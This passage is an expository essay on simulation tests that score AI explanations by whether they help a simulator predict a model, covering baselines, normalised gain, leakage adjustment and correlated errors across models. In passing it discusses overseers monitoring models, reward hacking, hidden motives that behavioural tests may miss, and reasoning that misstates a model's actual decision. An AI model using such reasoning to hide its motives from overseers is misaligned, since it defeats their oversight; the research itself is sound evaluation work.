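# Separating what a simulator already knows from what an explanation teaches it

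## What a simulation test is and what its score mixes together

A simulation test judges an explanation of an AI model's behaviour by whether it helps to predict that behaviour, a property researchers call simulatability. The tester asks a model, usually a large language model like those behind chatbots, a question and collects its answer and stated reasons. A person or a second model reads those reasons and predicts how the first model will answer a related question. Accurate predictions count in the explanation's favour. The test is attractive because nobody has a true explanation to compare with the model's own. Early studies used people as the predictors, but many recent ones use language models because people are expensive.

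Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) ran the test on 18 models in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. In one of their cases, a model reads a description of a man between 40 and 50 with chest pain that is not typical of heart disease. His blood sugar, resting electrocardiogram, cholesterol and blood pressure are all normal, and exercise brings on no angina. Asked whether he has heart disease, the model answers no. Its explanation goes through the findings one by one and lists five as most important, including the normal cholesterol and blood pressure. A second patient matches the first except that his cholesterol is borderline high and his blood pressure is high. The task is to predict what the model will answer about the second patient.

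The model that made the diagnosis is the target model, and whoever predicts its next answer is the simulator. The second patient is a counterfactual case, meaning an input related to the explained one, for which the simulator must predict the target's answer. Simulation accuracy is the share of such cases in which the simulator correctly predicts the target's answer. Whether the second man really has heart disease doesn't affect the score, so if the target misdiagnoses him, a good simulator predicts that misdiagnosis.

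The simulator is tested on a new patient because the explanation already gives the target's answer about the first one, concluding that he probably has no heart disease. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, give this as a reason for testing on new inputs. They add that an explanation that helps only with the input it came from is of little use, since a user would have to read a new one every time. But the new input shouldn't be too different from the original. Mayne and colleagues take an example from Chen's work in which a model explains, by comparing weights, that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea. If the next question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, the simulator needs to know what the target believes about dollar bills, which the explanation doesn't cover. They therefore changed at most two features of the original in most of their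 counterfactual cases.

### Six routes to a correct prediction

The simulator could get the second patient right in at least six ways, and several of them can operate at once.

The simulator may simply know some cardiology. It and the target then agree because each can work out the diagnosis on its own. On easy tasks, this explains nearly all of the agreement. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked simulators to predict how film reviews would be classified, as praise or criticism. The predictions matched the correct label almost 100% of the time, whatever explanations the prompt contained.

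Models can also agree, even on mistakes, because they learned from similar data in similar ways. Poché and colleagues balanced their test cases so that the target was right on half of them, which means a simulator that always gave the correct label would score 0.5. Yet simulators that saw only the task description and the class names scored above 0.7 on several datasets, which requires matching at least 40% of the target's errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors coincide more often between accurate models, and between models that share a developer or a base architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) finds that models' mistakes grow more similar as the models become more capable, even after correcting for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce.

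The simulator has also seen that the target answered no for the first patient, and the second patient is nearly the same man. Repeating "no" will be right whenever the target's answer doesn't change. For some targets, an earlier answer provides most of the information needed to predict the next one. Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model that Mayne and colleagues tested, picked the same class almost every time across whole datasets. Simulators that saw only the new case predicted its answers poorly because it behaved so unlike them, but seeing one of its earlier answers helped them a lot.

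An explanation can leak the answer, revealing it without conveying how the target decides. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a multiple-choice question about what marathon runners who push themselves too hard are prone to. The model chose "exhaustion" and explained that if you are running too hard, you are likely to be exhausted. Anyone can recover the choice from that sentence. Testing on a counterfactual case makes leaks harder, but an explanation that ends "and I would answer no for any man of his age" would still leak the answer. That remark might also be an accurate account of the target's policy, so the line between leaking and explaining is blurry here.

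Explanations also supply general reasoning that any competent author would have supplied. The heart-disease explanation includes the textbook point that normal blood pressure and cholesterol make diseased arteries less likely, which would help a simulator predict almost any model with basic medical knowledge. The explanation may also have an effect simply because it argues for "no". Without explanations, the simulators in the study by Mayne and colleagues predicted changes too often. When the target had kept its answer, they wrongly predicted a switch in 17% to 39% of cases, depending on the simulator. With explanations, the range fell to between 12% and 20%. Perhaps the simulators had learned how the target weighs the evidence, or perhaps reading a few paragraphs in defence of an answer just made them less likely to predict a switch. To test whether explanations help for reasons that aren't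 specific to the target, Mayne and colleagues swapped in explanations from other models that had given the same answer, and these still provided roughly nine tenths of the benefit.

The tester hopes to find information specific to this target. Mayne and colleagues give a good example from a task about which employees will soon leave their jobs. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a saleswoman would leave. GPT-5.2's explanation put the most weight on her short time at the company, and Sonnet's on her low pay and junior post given her age and education. In the counterfactual, she had a higher degree and had been at the company longer. GPT-5.2 now predicted that she would stay, while Sonnet predicted that she would leave. All five simulators predicted each model's answer correctly when given that model's explanation and incorrectly when given the other's. Knowledge of the job market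 would not have been enough to predict both answers, because the two models disagreed about the same woman.

A single accuracy figure combines all of this. Simulators predicted GPT-5.2's answers correctly 72.5% of the time before they saw its explanations and 82% of the time afterwards, so most of the 82% doesn't come from the explanations. Subtracting the first figure from the second gives the simulation gain, which Mayne and colleagues divide by the largest possible gain to get a normalised gain. Subtraction removes the accuracy that simulators reach without an explanation, but it doesn't separate the effects of leaked answers, general reasoning and target-specific information.

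### Why an overseer cares which route it was

How a simulator gets its predictions right matters to an overseer, meaning whoever has to decide how far to trust a model. *Self-CTRL* (2026) describes an overseer using predictions to work out in advance when a model will comply with a request, when it will refuse, and when it may misbehave under hostile inputs. A simulator that succeeds because the target resembles other models will fail where that resemblance ends, and those are often the cases the overseer is worried about.

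How often do models part ways? Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, measured 12 models on nine behavioural tests and asked how well the average behaviour of the other models predicted each one. On a test of capability the correlation was +0.83, because models largely find the same subjects hard. On a test of whether AI agents violate the policies they work under, it was −0.09. They also estimated how much of the reliably measurable variation belongs to the individual model, using the quantity

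1 − (r_pool / c)²

where r_pool is the correlation between a model's behaviour and the average of the others, and c is the highest correlation that measurement noise would allow even a perfect predictor. The result ran from about 0.04 on capability to about 0.97 on agentic policy tests. Blandfort and Pawar treat these as rough rankings that depend on which models are in the pool, and they measured rates of behaviour across conditions, not single answers. Still, the spread is enormous. A simulator that relied on what models generally do would look excellent on the first test and be worthless on the second.

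The split also doesn't closely match the distinction between harmless and dangerous behaviour. On reward hacking, where a model games the grading of its task, other models' behaviour predicted the target's at +0.89, so an overseer could predict it quite well without any explanation. But the overseer cannot assume that a simulator's good record on one kind of behaviour carries over to another without knowing where that record came from.

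Resemblance causes a further problem when the simulator is also supposed to catch the target's mistakes. A simulator that tends to make the same mistakes as the target will predict them well but fail to recognize them as mistakes. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) finds a correlation of 0.25 between the errors in the outputs of 15 open-weight models from five families. It also notes that measuring shared error normally requires correct answers, which are usually unavailable in deployment.

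### Useful for prediction, faithful to the computation

Even a prediction based on target-specific information doesn't show how the target reached its answer. Poché and colleagues and Chen and colleagues call an explanation faithful if it matches the model's own decision process. An explanation can be faithful without being useful for prediction, and the reverse is also possible. Chen and colleagues point out that a model's raw weights are a perfectly faithful account of what it computes, but that no human could use them to predict anything. The swapped explanations did help with prediction, but they cannot have been reports of the target's internal workings, because a different model wrote them without access to those workings.

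The terminology is not settled. Mayne and colleagues hold that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model on related inputs, and they measure faithfulness by the gain in the observer's accuracy. That definition is workable, but readers may take "faithfulness" to mean more than the test can show. *Self-CTRL* gives the hypothetical example of a model that says it refuses a prompt if and only if the prompt contains the word "bomb". If the rule is accurate, an overseer can use it to find where the model refuses too much or too little, regardless of how the model works internally. That may be enough for monitoring refusals, but it is not enough for an overseer who suspects the model of hiding a motive, because a hidden motive may not change the model's behavior on any of the test cases.

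### Where the test came from

Simulation tests began in explainable AI, the field that tries to make machine-learning models understandable to people. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), by Doshi-Velez and Kim, proposed two exercises for human subjects. In forward simulation, the subject sees an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, the subject sees an input, an output and an explanation, and works out what would have to change to get a different output.

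Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, gave the counterfactual exercise its current form, in which the subject predicts the model's output on an edited input. They tested five explanation methods on 32 undergraduates and measured the students' accuracy before and after they saw explanations. They balanced the examples by whether the model was right, so that students could not score well by guessing the true label. Few of the methods clearly helped. The students' ratings of the explanations did not predict which ones helped, which is a good reason to run the test instead of asking people what they like.

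Later in 2020, Hase and colleagues applied the approach to explanations in ordinary language, using a language model as the simulator. They described two of the six routes, arguing that a simulator's success does not measure the quality of the explanation if the simulator could have guessed the answer from the input alone, or if the explanation restates the answer.

Chen and colleagues then used counterfactual cases to test free-form explanations. If a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader will expect it to say that penguins can fly too. Their main score, simulation precision, is the share of cases in which the reader's inference matches the model's answer, and the reader always sees the explanation. Precision was about 80% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on two-way choices, which they considered low. But without a score for readers who don't see the explanation, we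 can't tell how much the explanations contributed to that 80%. The content of the explanations did affect the score. When Chen and colleagues made a model defend the answer it had not chosen, precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%. This drop shows that a bad explanation can make predictions less accurate, but it leaves open whether an ordinary explanation improves them.

Whether an explanation seems to help can depend on whether the test includes simulators without it. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) applied the test to unusual behaviour and mistakes on open-ended prompts, and compared simulators that had the explanation with simulators that had only the transcript. Across five simulators, the untrained models' explanations did not improve accuracy. After training meant to improve them, the explanations helped the weak simulators and hurt the strong ones, because the explanations were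 confident, specific and often wrong. Measuring accuracy only with the explanation would have shown neither result.

Psychologists met the same problem in the 1950s. *Processes Affecting "Understanding of Others" and "Assumed Similarity"* (Cronbach, 1954) showed that a judge's accuracy in predicting another person's questionnaire answers mixes knowledge of how people generally answer, the assumption that others are like oneself, and knowledge of that particular person. Assuming similarity can even make the predictions more accurate (Kenny, 2021). Research on human judgment also produced the lens model, a regression method for separating such scores into their components.

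## Measuring what the simulator predicts without the explanation

An evaluator can do some of this separation without regression by running one simulator on the same cases several times, giving it a little more to read each time, and seeing where its accuracy rises. The explanation can't account for anything the simulator gets right before reading it.

### Adding one item at a time

| What the simulator reads | What the accuracy, or its rise over the row above, measures |
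|---|---|
| The new case alone | Knowledge of the task and of how models tend to answer |
| Also the original case and the target's answer to it | What one observed answer reveals about the target |
| Also the target's answers to several other cases | What more observation of its behaviour reveals |
| Also the explanation | What the explanation adds to the observed behaviour |

In the heart-disease example, the simulator first sees only the details of the man with high blood pressure and borderline cholesterol, and predicts what an unnamed model will say about him. Then it sees that the target answered no for a nearly identical man. Next it might see the target's diagnoses of ten more patients, not including the one it has to predict. It reads the target's reasons last.

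The explanation comes last because its contribution overlaps with the others. Suppose the explanation is that high blood pressure determines the diagnosis, and the ten extra diagnoses show the same thing. Whichever of the two the simulator reads first will produce the rise in accuracy. With the explanation last, the final rise reflects only what the simulator couldn't work out from the answers. An evaluator who wants to know whether an explanation can replace collecting answers could reasonably swap the last two rows.

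Mayne and colleagues leave out the extra answers in their main experiment. Their simulators receive the original case, the target's answer and the new case, first without the explanation and then with it. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), which describes a way of training models to give more faithful reasoning, makes the same comparison. Its "outcome-only simulator" receives the earlier answer but not the reasoning.

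The simulator's instructions should be the same with and without the explanation, which is difficult when they refer to the explanation. The simulator prompt in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) asks for a prediction of the AI's behaviour, not for the right answer. It also advises the simulator to attend to what the AI's reasoning relied on and to apply the same decision process to the new question. A simulator with no reasoning to read can't follow this advice. But if only the simulator that sees the reasoning gets the advice, part of any rise in its score could come from the advice. Agreement with the target generally fell when Poché and colleagues explicitly told simulators to simulate the target, so wording does affect scores.

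### Simulation gain and its normalised form

The no-explanation baseline is the simulator's accuracy when it has everything except the explanation. Simulation gain is the rise from there:

simulation gain = A_with − A_without

where A_with and A_without are simulation accuracy with and without the explanation. A simulator that already gets 90% right can gain at most 10 points however good the explanation is, while one that gets 60% right can gain 40. Mayne and colleagues therefore divide the gain by the room left for improvement, and call the result normalised simulatability gain, or NSG:

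NSG = (A_with − A_without) / (1 − A_without)

In a plain-language summary of the work, Mayne, Kang and colleagues describe NSG as how much of the gap to perfect prediction the explanations close. An NSG of 1 means the simulator predicts perfectly with the explanation, 0 means the explanation made no difference, and a negative value means it made predictions worse.

For Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight model from Google, simulators predicted the model's answers correctly 70.37% of the time without its explanations and 81.19% of the time with them, a gain of 10.82 points. Dividing that gain by the 29.63% error rate without explanations gives an NSG of 36.5%, which means the simulators made 36.5% fewer wrong predictions when they had the explanations.

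That was the highest NSG among the 18 target models. The lowest was 11.0%, for Qwen3-0.6B, and the raw gains ranged from 3.8 to 10.8 points. The experiment covered seven datasets: heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer recurrence, staff turnover, income, a bank's marketing calls, and dilemmas in which a self-driving car must harm one group of people or another. Mayne and colleagues took 1,000 pairs of original and counterfactual cases from each. They generated the car dilemmas, but in the other six datasets both cases in a pair were existing entries. Each target answered every case once, and five simulators predicted the answers with and without the explanations.

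Dividing the gain by the remaining room for improvement can change how two models rank. Gemini 3 Pro's explanations produced a larger raw gain than Gemini 3 Flash's (8.06 points against 7.81) but a smaller NSG (28.4% against 30.8%), because simulators predicted Flash more accurately without explanations.

NSG also varied a lot between tasks. Across all targets, it was 42.8% on diabetes and 6.0% on the car dilemmas. Gemma 3 12B had an NSG of 33.7% overall but −30.4% on the dilemmas, where simulators predicted less accurately with its explanations than without them. In a further test with Qwen3-32B as the target, NSG fell as Mayne and colleagues raised the maximum number of features that could differ between the two cases from one to three to five.

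### What the baseline leaves out

In a separate experiment, Mayne and colleagues used only the six Qwen 3 models as targets and gave the baseline simulators nothing but the new case. Qwen3-0.6B, which had the lowest NSG in the main experiment, now had the highest of the six, although its explanations were no better. It picks the same class almost every time, and the new comparison combined the benefit of seeing one earlier answer with the benefit of the explanation. Adding the earlier answer first and then the explanation would have shown a large rise from the answer and a small one from the explanation. A simulator shown a dozen of the model's answers would presumably notice the pattern, and the explanation might then add almost nothing.

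A baseline can also be incomplete by accident. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked three small open-weight models questions about Wikipedia passages and had GPT-5 mini predict each model's answer to a second question on the same passage. Giving GPT-5 mini the model's step-by-step reasoning raised the share of exact matches by 18 to 24 points, while giving it a short justification that the model had written after answering raised the share by only 3 to 4 points.

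They describe the simulator as receiving the whole original input, but the prompts they print omit the passage and contain the two questions, the target's answer and the explanation. If they ran those prompts, the simulator without an explanation had to predict an answer copied from a text it was not given. Any explanation that quoted the text would then help, even if it conveyed nothing about the target.

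A control with Llama 3 8B as the target supports the same conclusion. Hong and Roth took a random sentence from the passage and told the simulator that the model had mainly relied on it. This raised exact matches by 4.5 points, more than the 3.2 points from the model's own justifications. When they instead used the sentence that most affected the answer, which they found by altering parts of the passage, exact matches rose by 16.9 points. So the choice of sentence mattered, but a fair amount of the benefit came from seeing any of the text.

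In the same study, the justifications turned 90 of 1,204 predictions about Llama 3 8B from wrong to right and 51 from right to wrong. An evaluator who reported only the net gain of 3.2 points would miss most of these 141 changes.

### Stronger simulators gain less

Mayne and colleagues also report results for each simulator. The NSG column below can be calculated from the accuracies. The last column gives the rate of false changes, which is how often the simulator predicted a switch when the target kept its answer.

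| Simulator | Accuracy without → with explanation | Gain (points) | NSG | False changes without → with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0% → 76.9% | 11.9 | 34% | 38.8% → 20.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 66.9% → 77.8% | 10.9 | 33% | 35.4% → 18.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.2% → 79.5% | 11.3 | 36% | 29.9% → 14.5% |
| GPT-5 mini | 77.9% → 83.2% | 5.2 | 24% | 21.0% → 13.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.4% → 84.2% | 4.8 | 23% | 17.2% → 11.8% |

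The explanations added 11 or 12 points for the three weaker simulators and about 5 for the two stronger ones. Normalising narrows the difference but doesn't remove it. I find it most telling that the stronger simulators did about as well without any explanation as the weaker ones did with one. A more capable model may therefore be able to work out much of what the explanations supply. The comparison is imperfect because the weaker simulators made about 122,000 pairs of predictions each and the stronger ones fewer than 20,000, so the mix of cases may differ.

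The ranking of the targets varies less between simulators than the scores do. Mayne and colleagues measured the five simulators' agreement on the ranking with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for complete agreement, and got 0.75. It rose to 0.95 when they compared averages over different sets of four simulators. An evaluator can therefore say with some confidence that one model's explanations help more than another's, but needs to name the simulator when making a claim like "explanations close a third of the gap".

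The choice of simulator depends on the purpose. In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) used only the three weaker simulators, arguing that stronger ones leave less uplift to measure. That is reasonable for their purpose of comparing versions of a model. An overseer who would use the best available simulator should care more about the gain measured with that simulator, even though it is smaller.

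### When the simulator may decline to guess

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) also reports a gap between weak and strong simulators in an earlier experiment. It used yes/no questions that need some unstated background knowledge, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. The simulator first saw a question, the target's answer and a follow-up question, and then saw the explanation as well. Adding the explanation produced average gains of 30 to 32 points when GPT-3.5 was the simulator and 15 to 16 points when it was GPT-4.1.

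Scoring may explain much of why these gains look far larger than those in Mayne and colleagues' experiment. The simulators could decline to guess, and Hong and Roth counted that as a wrong answer. In one condition, GPT-3.5 predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions that GPT-4 had written. When GPT-3.5 was also given GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning, its accuracy rose from 47.6% to 80.7%, but the share of questions on which it guessed also rose, from 56.6% to 91.4%. On the questions where it did guess, accuracy rose only from 84.3% to 88.2%.

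The reasoning therefore mostly made the simulator answer more often. If a coin toss had decided the answer whenever the simulator gave none, it would have scored about 69% without the reasoning and 85% with it, a gain of about 16 points instead of 33.

Hong and Roth made their 28 human volunteers answer yes or no every time and rate their confidence separately from 1 to 5. With explanations, accuracy went from 61.4% to 63.4%, while average confidence went from 3.21 to 4.38. The explanations always came in the second phase, so practice could account for some of even the two-point gain in accuracy. Measuring confidence separately from accuracy is the better design for model simulators too, because otherwise an explanation that only raises the simulator's confidence will show up as a gain.

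### Predicting changes that don't happen

The false changes in the table may arise because showing two nearly identical cases side by side makes the task seem to be about the difference between them. Explanations cut the rate of false changes by about half in the weaker simulators and about a third in the stronger ones.

This could account for a large part of the gain. If the targets kept their answer on 65% of the cases, the 18.4-point fall in Qwen3-32B's false changes would contribute 12.0 points (0.65 × 18.4), enough to cover its whole gain of 11.9 points.

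Lewis-Lim and colleagues found this kind of pattern when they ran the test on the same seven datasets with three small reasoning models as targets. On the cases where a target changed its answer, reading its reasoning made the simulators 2 to 3 points less accurate. Accuracy rose overall, so the net gain must have come from cases where the answer stayed the same.

It is less clear whether this makes the gain an artefact. Mayne and colleagues think that the explanations correct an error in the simulators, and that accuracy with the explanation is therefore a closer guide to faithfulness than the gain suggests. But telling the simulators that the model rarely changes its answer would correct the same error without explaining anything.

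Some evidence suggests that the explanations do more than such a note would. A simulator that had only become more reluctant to predict changes would avoid false changes but also miss many real ones. In the weaker simulators, false changes fell by 15 to 18 points, while in Lewis-Lim and colleagues' experiment accuracy on real changes fell by only 2 or 3 points. The two results come from different targets, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the simulators also got better at telling which differences matter. Explanations by other models can help show whether they learned this about the particular target or about the task in general.

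The habit also depends on the task. In Hong and Roth's yes/no experiment, explanations nearly always made simulators repeat the target's original answer less often. With GPT-4 as the target and GPT-4.1 as the simulator, repetition fell by 2 to 10 points. The follow-up questions in this experiment changed the target's answer more often, 35% to 53% of the time depending on how Hong and Roth constructed them. The drop in repetition counts against the idea that explanations work only by arguing for the original answer, which should have increased repetition.

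The problem would be visible if reports also gave accuracy separately for changed and unchanged cases, and the score of a rule that always repeats the target's earlier answer. That rule needs no simulator, and its score equals the share of cases where the target didn't change. If the simulator with the explanation can't beat the rule, its gain over a poor baseline means little.

### High baselines and inconsistent targets

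NSG becomes unstable when the baseline is high, because its denominator becomes small. One extra point of accuracy adds 3.3 points of NSG at a baseline of 70%, but 20 points at a baseline of 95%. A fall from 95% to 90% gives an NSG of −100%. In a test of a few hundred cases, a one-point difference in accuracy can easily be noise. Mayne and colleagues warn about this instability, which is a good reason to publish both accuracies next to the NSG, with a confidence interval.

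One way around the problem is to keep only the cases that the simulator finds hard. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* uses cases where the target's behaviour surprises the simulator, so that the simulator has to rely on the reasoning. This selection makes sense for training, but it can bias a measurement. If an evaluator keeps only the cases that the unaided simulator got wrong, the baseline accuracy is zero by construction, and a simulator that changed some of its predictions at random would seem to have learned something. Choosing the hard cases with one simulator and measuring the gain with another reduces this effect, but the result still describes only hard cases.

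Perfect prediction may also be impossible. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a target can give different answers to the same question, and a simulator can't determine from an explanation of an earlier case which answer will come next. Mayne and colleagues estimated the resulting ceiling for two targets by asking each the same questions many times and scoring an imaginary oracle that always predicts the target's most common answer. The oracle's NSG was 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B.

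The explanations of these two models had almost the same NSG, 35.6% and 34.9%. Relative to the ceilings, though, Qwen's explanations achieved about 46% of the attainable gain and Gemma's about 38%. For both models, something other than the target's inconsistency causes most of the remaining error.

An estimate of the ceiling from few samples tends to be too high. If a target answers yes and no equally often, the more common answer in ten samples will make up about 62% of them on average, although nobody could expect to predict the next answer correctly more than half the time. The evaluator can avoid this by finding the most common answer in one batch of samples and measuring how often it appears in another.

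A lower ceiling can reduce NSG even when the explanations are no worse. Lewis-Lim and colleagues trained their three target models to reason more briefly, and NSG fell significantly in 11 of 15 settings. In most of the settings where it fell, the lower ceiling accounted for over half the loss. When asked whether patients had diabetes, one of the models, Olmo3-7B, originally answered yes for every patient whose glucose was in the diabetic range and no for 99% of the others, and its reasoning cited glucose as the deciding factor. After one version of the training, it answered yes for about half of the patients with prediabetic glucose and a quarter of those with normal glucose, but its reasoning still presented prediabetic glucose as the main risk factor. NSG on that dataset fell from 76.7% to 11.8%.

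A fully faithful explanation of such a model would mention that the model could have answered differently. GPT-5.2 did something like this on one of the car dilemmas, where it said that the outcomes were equivalent and that it had picked one arbitrarily. A test that collects one answer per case can't check that statement. The evaluator would have to sample the target's answer many times and compare the proportions with the simulator's predicted probabilities.

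## Keeping task-solving and leaked answers out of the score

Subtracting the no-explanation baseline removes the credit a simulator gets for solving the task itself, but it doesn't make the simulator use the explanation. If the simulator keeps solving the task itself, there will be almost no gain, and even a good explanation will look useless. Leaked answers, by contrast, can produce a large gain even when the explanation conveys nothing about how the target decides.

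### When the simulator solves the task instead

In September 2026, Poché and colleagues repeated and extended an earlier simulation test, ConSim, and found that explanations barely changed the simulators' predictions. Their targets were ready-made text classifiers that sorted news stories by topic, biographies by occupation, and reviews and short messages by sentiment or emotion. For each run they chose 40 texts, half of which the target had misclassified, and set 20 aside for the test. The simulator never saw an explanation of a test text. Every prompt described the task and named the classes, and the rest depended on the condition:

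| Condition | Other 20 texts, with the target's answers | Explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Task only | No | None |
| Examples only | Yes | None |
| Class concepts | No | The concepts that matter most for each class |
| Class concepts with examples | Yes | The same |
| Class and example concepts | Yes | Also the concepts behind each example's answer |
| Word scores | Yes | How much each word influenced an example's answer |
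| Rationales | Yes | A written justification of each example's answer |

A concept is a pattern in the target's internal activity, which the simulator receives as a short list of words. A separate language model wrote the rationales, so they couldn't include information available only to the target. The simulators were four open-weight language models: Qwen-3.5-9B, Gemma-4-12B, Phi-4 and Llama-3.1-8B.

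The task-only condition is the one in which simulators scored above 0.7 on several datasets. Since the target was wrong on half of the cases, the score is

score = ½a + ½e

where a is the simulator's agreement with the target on the cases the target got right, and e is its agreement on the cases the target got wrong. A score of 0.7 requires e = 0.4 even if a is perfect, and more if it isn't, which is why the simulators must have matched at least 40% of the target's errors. They did so without having seen a single one of its answers. Some of those errors may not be real. If a biography carries the wrong occupation label, a target and a simulator that both read it correctly will both count as wrong.

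Simulators agreed with the target only 45% to 53% of the time on the film reviews where they nearly always gave the correct label, because their skill at the task made them bad at simulation.

Explanations changed little, with 77% to 90% of predictions staying the same across conditions. For Qwen, Gemma and Phi, concepts generally added one to three points over the matching condition without explanations. Word scores helped significantly only with Qwen, and rationales didn't reliably help any of the three. Llama mostly did worse with explanations.

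Even the quality of the concepts hardly affected the score. When the classes were dentist, physician and surgeon, one method's leading concept for dentists was a list of academic words such as "Professor" and "Faculty", which counted against the dentist class. Another method's concept included "Dentistry" and "teeth". The average score was 0.712 with either method.

Scores generally fell when the simulator was explicitly instructed to simulate the target by giving the classifier's output "even when you would otherwise disagree". A simulator that is told to disagree sometimes, but can't tell when, may depart from the correct label on the wrong inputs.

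Poché and colleagues don't conclude that the simulators ignored the explanations. The explanations may have contained little that the simulators didn't already know, or the simulators may have found it easier to classify the text than to work out the target's habits. The simulators all had at most 15 billion parameters and didn't reason before answering, so larger models might make better use of the same material.

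### Making prior knowledge insufficient

Poché and colleagues included extra cases that the target gets wrong, and they recommend doing so. This keeps a simulator that only knows the right answers from scoring well, but a simulator can still get credit for errors it shares with the target. The score also no longer measures the simulator's accuracy in ordinary use, because the target is wrong on half the sample.

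They also suggest using new or difficult tasks. Explanations helped most clearly with emotions that are easy to confuse, such as anger and annoyance, where simulators did worse on their own.

Evaluators can also give the target a rule that nobody could guess. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) describes a test in which trigger words overrode a small model's normal decision. Some rules required two triggers together, while others required any one trigger. The simulators didn't see the rules, and 30 of the 55 test texts contained only some of the triggers.

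Explanations that scored words one at a time helped little, because a trigger word matters under either kind of rule. Simulators almost always failed when a text contained only one of two required triggers. Adding information on whether pairs of words reinforced each other or made each other redundant raised one simulator from 44 correct predictions to 54 and another from 41 to 53. A third improved slightly, and the fourth did not improve.

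This is good evidence that the added information was about the target, since knowledge of the task couldn't supply it. But 44 out of 55 is already 80%, so a simulator can get many cases right without understanding the rule, even when the rule is arbitrary. Success with planted rules also doesn't guarantee that the same kind of explanation will describe behaviour the target learned in training.

### Hiding class names creates a leak

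ConSim instead counters task-solving by replacing the class names with labels like Class_0 and Class_1. A simulator that sees only the task description should then score no better than chance, because it can learn what the labels mean only from the examples and explanations.

When class names are hidden behind labels such as Class_0, an explanation can raise the score just by revealing what the labels mean. Poché and colleagues demonstrated this with a control they call classes-as-concepts, which uses the class name itself as the explanation. If the target answers "surgeon", the explanation is "surgeon". With the class names visible, this control scored within 0.002 of having no explanation. With the names hidden, it linked Class_0 to "surgeon" and outscored every real method, beating the best of them by 0.022 and no explanation by 0.138.

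The control contains nothing about how the target distinguishes surgeons from physicians, but it gives the simulator back the class names, so the simulator can return to solving the task. Real explanations may raise the score in the same way, since a concept that includes "Dentistry" and "teeth" makes it easy to guess which label means dentist. Removing the class names from the explanations wouldn't fix this, because synonyms and related words would still reveal them.

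The heart-disease test would have the same problem if the answers were A and B instead of yes and no. An explanation that mentioned healthy arteries would show which letter meant no disease. An evaluator who hides the class names should therefore include the classes-as-concepts control and give a real method little credit unless it beats that control.

### Adjusting the gain for leaks

In 2020, Hase and colleagues proposed an early correction for leaks called leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS). They used it for forward simulation, where leaks are very common because the explanation is about the answer to be predicted. They estimated that even human-written explanations leaked the answer about 85% of the time on a set of commonsense questions and about 97% of the time on a task about whether one sentence follows from another.

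The calculation has five steps:

1. Train a simulator on the target's answers, sometimes withholding the question and sometimes the explanation, so that it learns to predict from either one.
2. Collect its predictions from the question alone, the explanation alone, and both together.
3. Count a case as leaking if the explanation alone produces a correct prediction.
4. Calculate the gain from adding the explanation to the question, separately for leaking and non-leaking cases.
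5. Average the two gains, giving each group equal weight.

Suppose that 90 out of 100 explanations leak:

| Cases | Number | Correct from question alone | Correct with explanation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 90 | 63 | 90 | 30 points |
| Non-leaking | 10 | 6 | 5 | −10 points |
| All | 100 | 69 | 95 | 26 points |

The ordinary gain is 26 points, but LAS is (30 − 10) / 2 = 10 points. The adjustment can be large in practice. In the sentence task, the simulator reached 93.7% accuracy with one model's explanations, but their LAS was −15.8 because the explanations that didn't leak the answer tended to mislead the simulator.

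LAS is less stable than the ordinary gain because ten cases now determine half of the score. If the simulator got one more of them right, the ordinary gain would rise by one point and LAS by five. In Hase and colleagues' own results, one model whose explanations almost always leaked had a LAS of 2.7 with a margin of error of 8.6.

The averaging doesn't remove the leaks either. If the ten non-leaking explanations had made no difference, LAS would have been 15 points, all from cases where the explanation gave the answer away. Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues point out in *Evaluating Explanations* (2020) that LAS can be high when all but one of the explanations leak, and that it is undefined when all of them do.

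Sia, Belyy and colleagues (2022), in *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI*, found that LAS could reward empty explanations. They had a model write explanations from the full case and the label, and then from the label alone. Explanations written from the label alone can't contain anything about the case except the answer, yet they had a higher LAS (0.068) than those written from both the case and the label (0.047).

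The leak detector makes mistakes too. When three of the LAS researchers acted as the simulator, they could recover the answer from 87 of the 214 explanations that the model had classed as non-leaking. The detector can also mistake lucky guesses for leaks. On yes/no questions, a simulator will be right about half the time after reading an explanation with no useful content, and LAS counts each of those cases as a leak. Hase and colleagues tried grading leakage on a finer scale, using the simulator's calibrated probabilities, and this typically changed the scores by less than a point.

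Counterfactual tests need a different detector. The explanation for the first heart patient reveals that the target answered no, so a simulator that reads only this explanation will probably guess no for the second patient too. The detector would then mostly separate cases where the target's answer stayed the same from cases where it changed. A fairer check would compare this simulator with one that sees only the target's first answer. If the explanation leads to more accurate predictions than the first answer alone, with the second patient still hidden from both simulators, it may be leaking the target's second answer.

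I would treat LAS mainly as a reason to report the non-leaking cases separately and to state how many there are. Its subtraction removes credit for task-solving, and its grouping helps expose leaks, but the combined score still rewards leaks.

### Showing explanations only while the simulator learns

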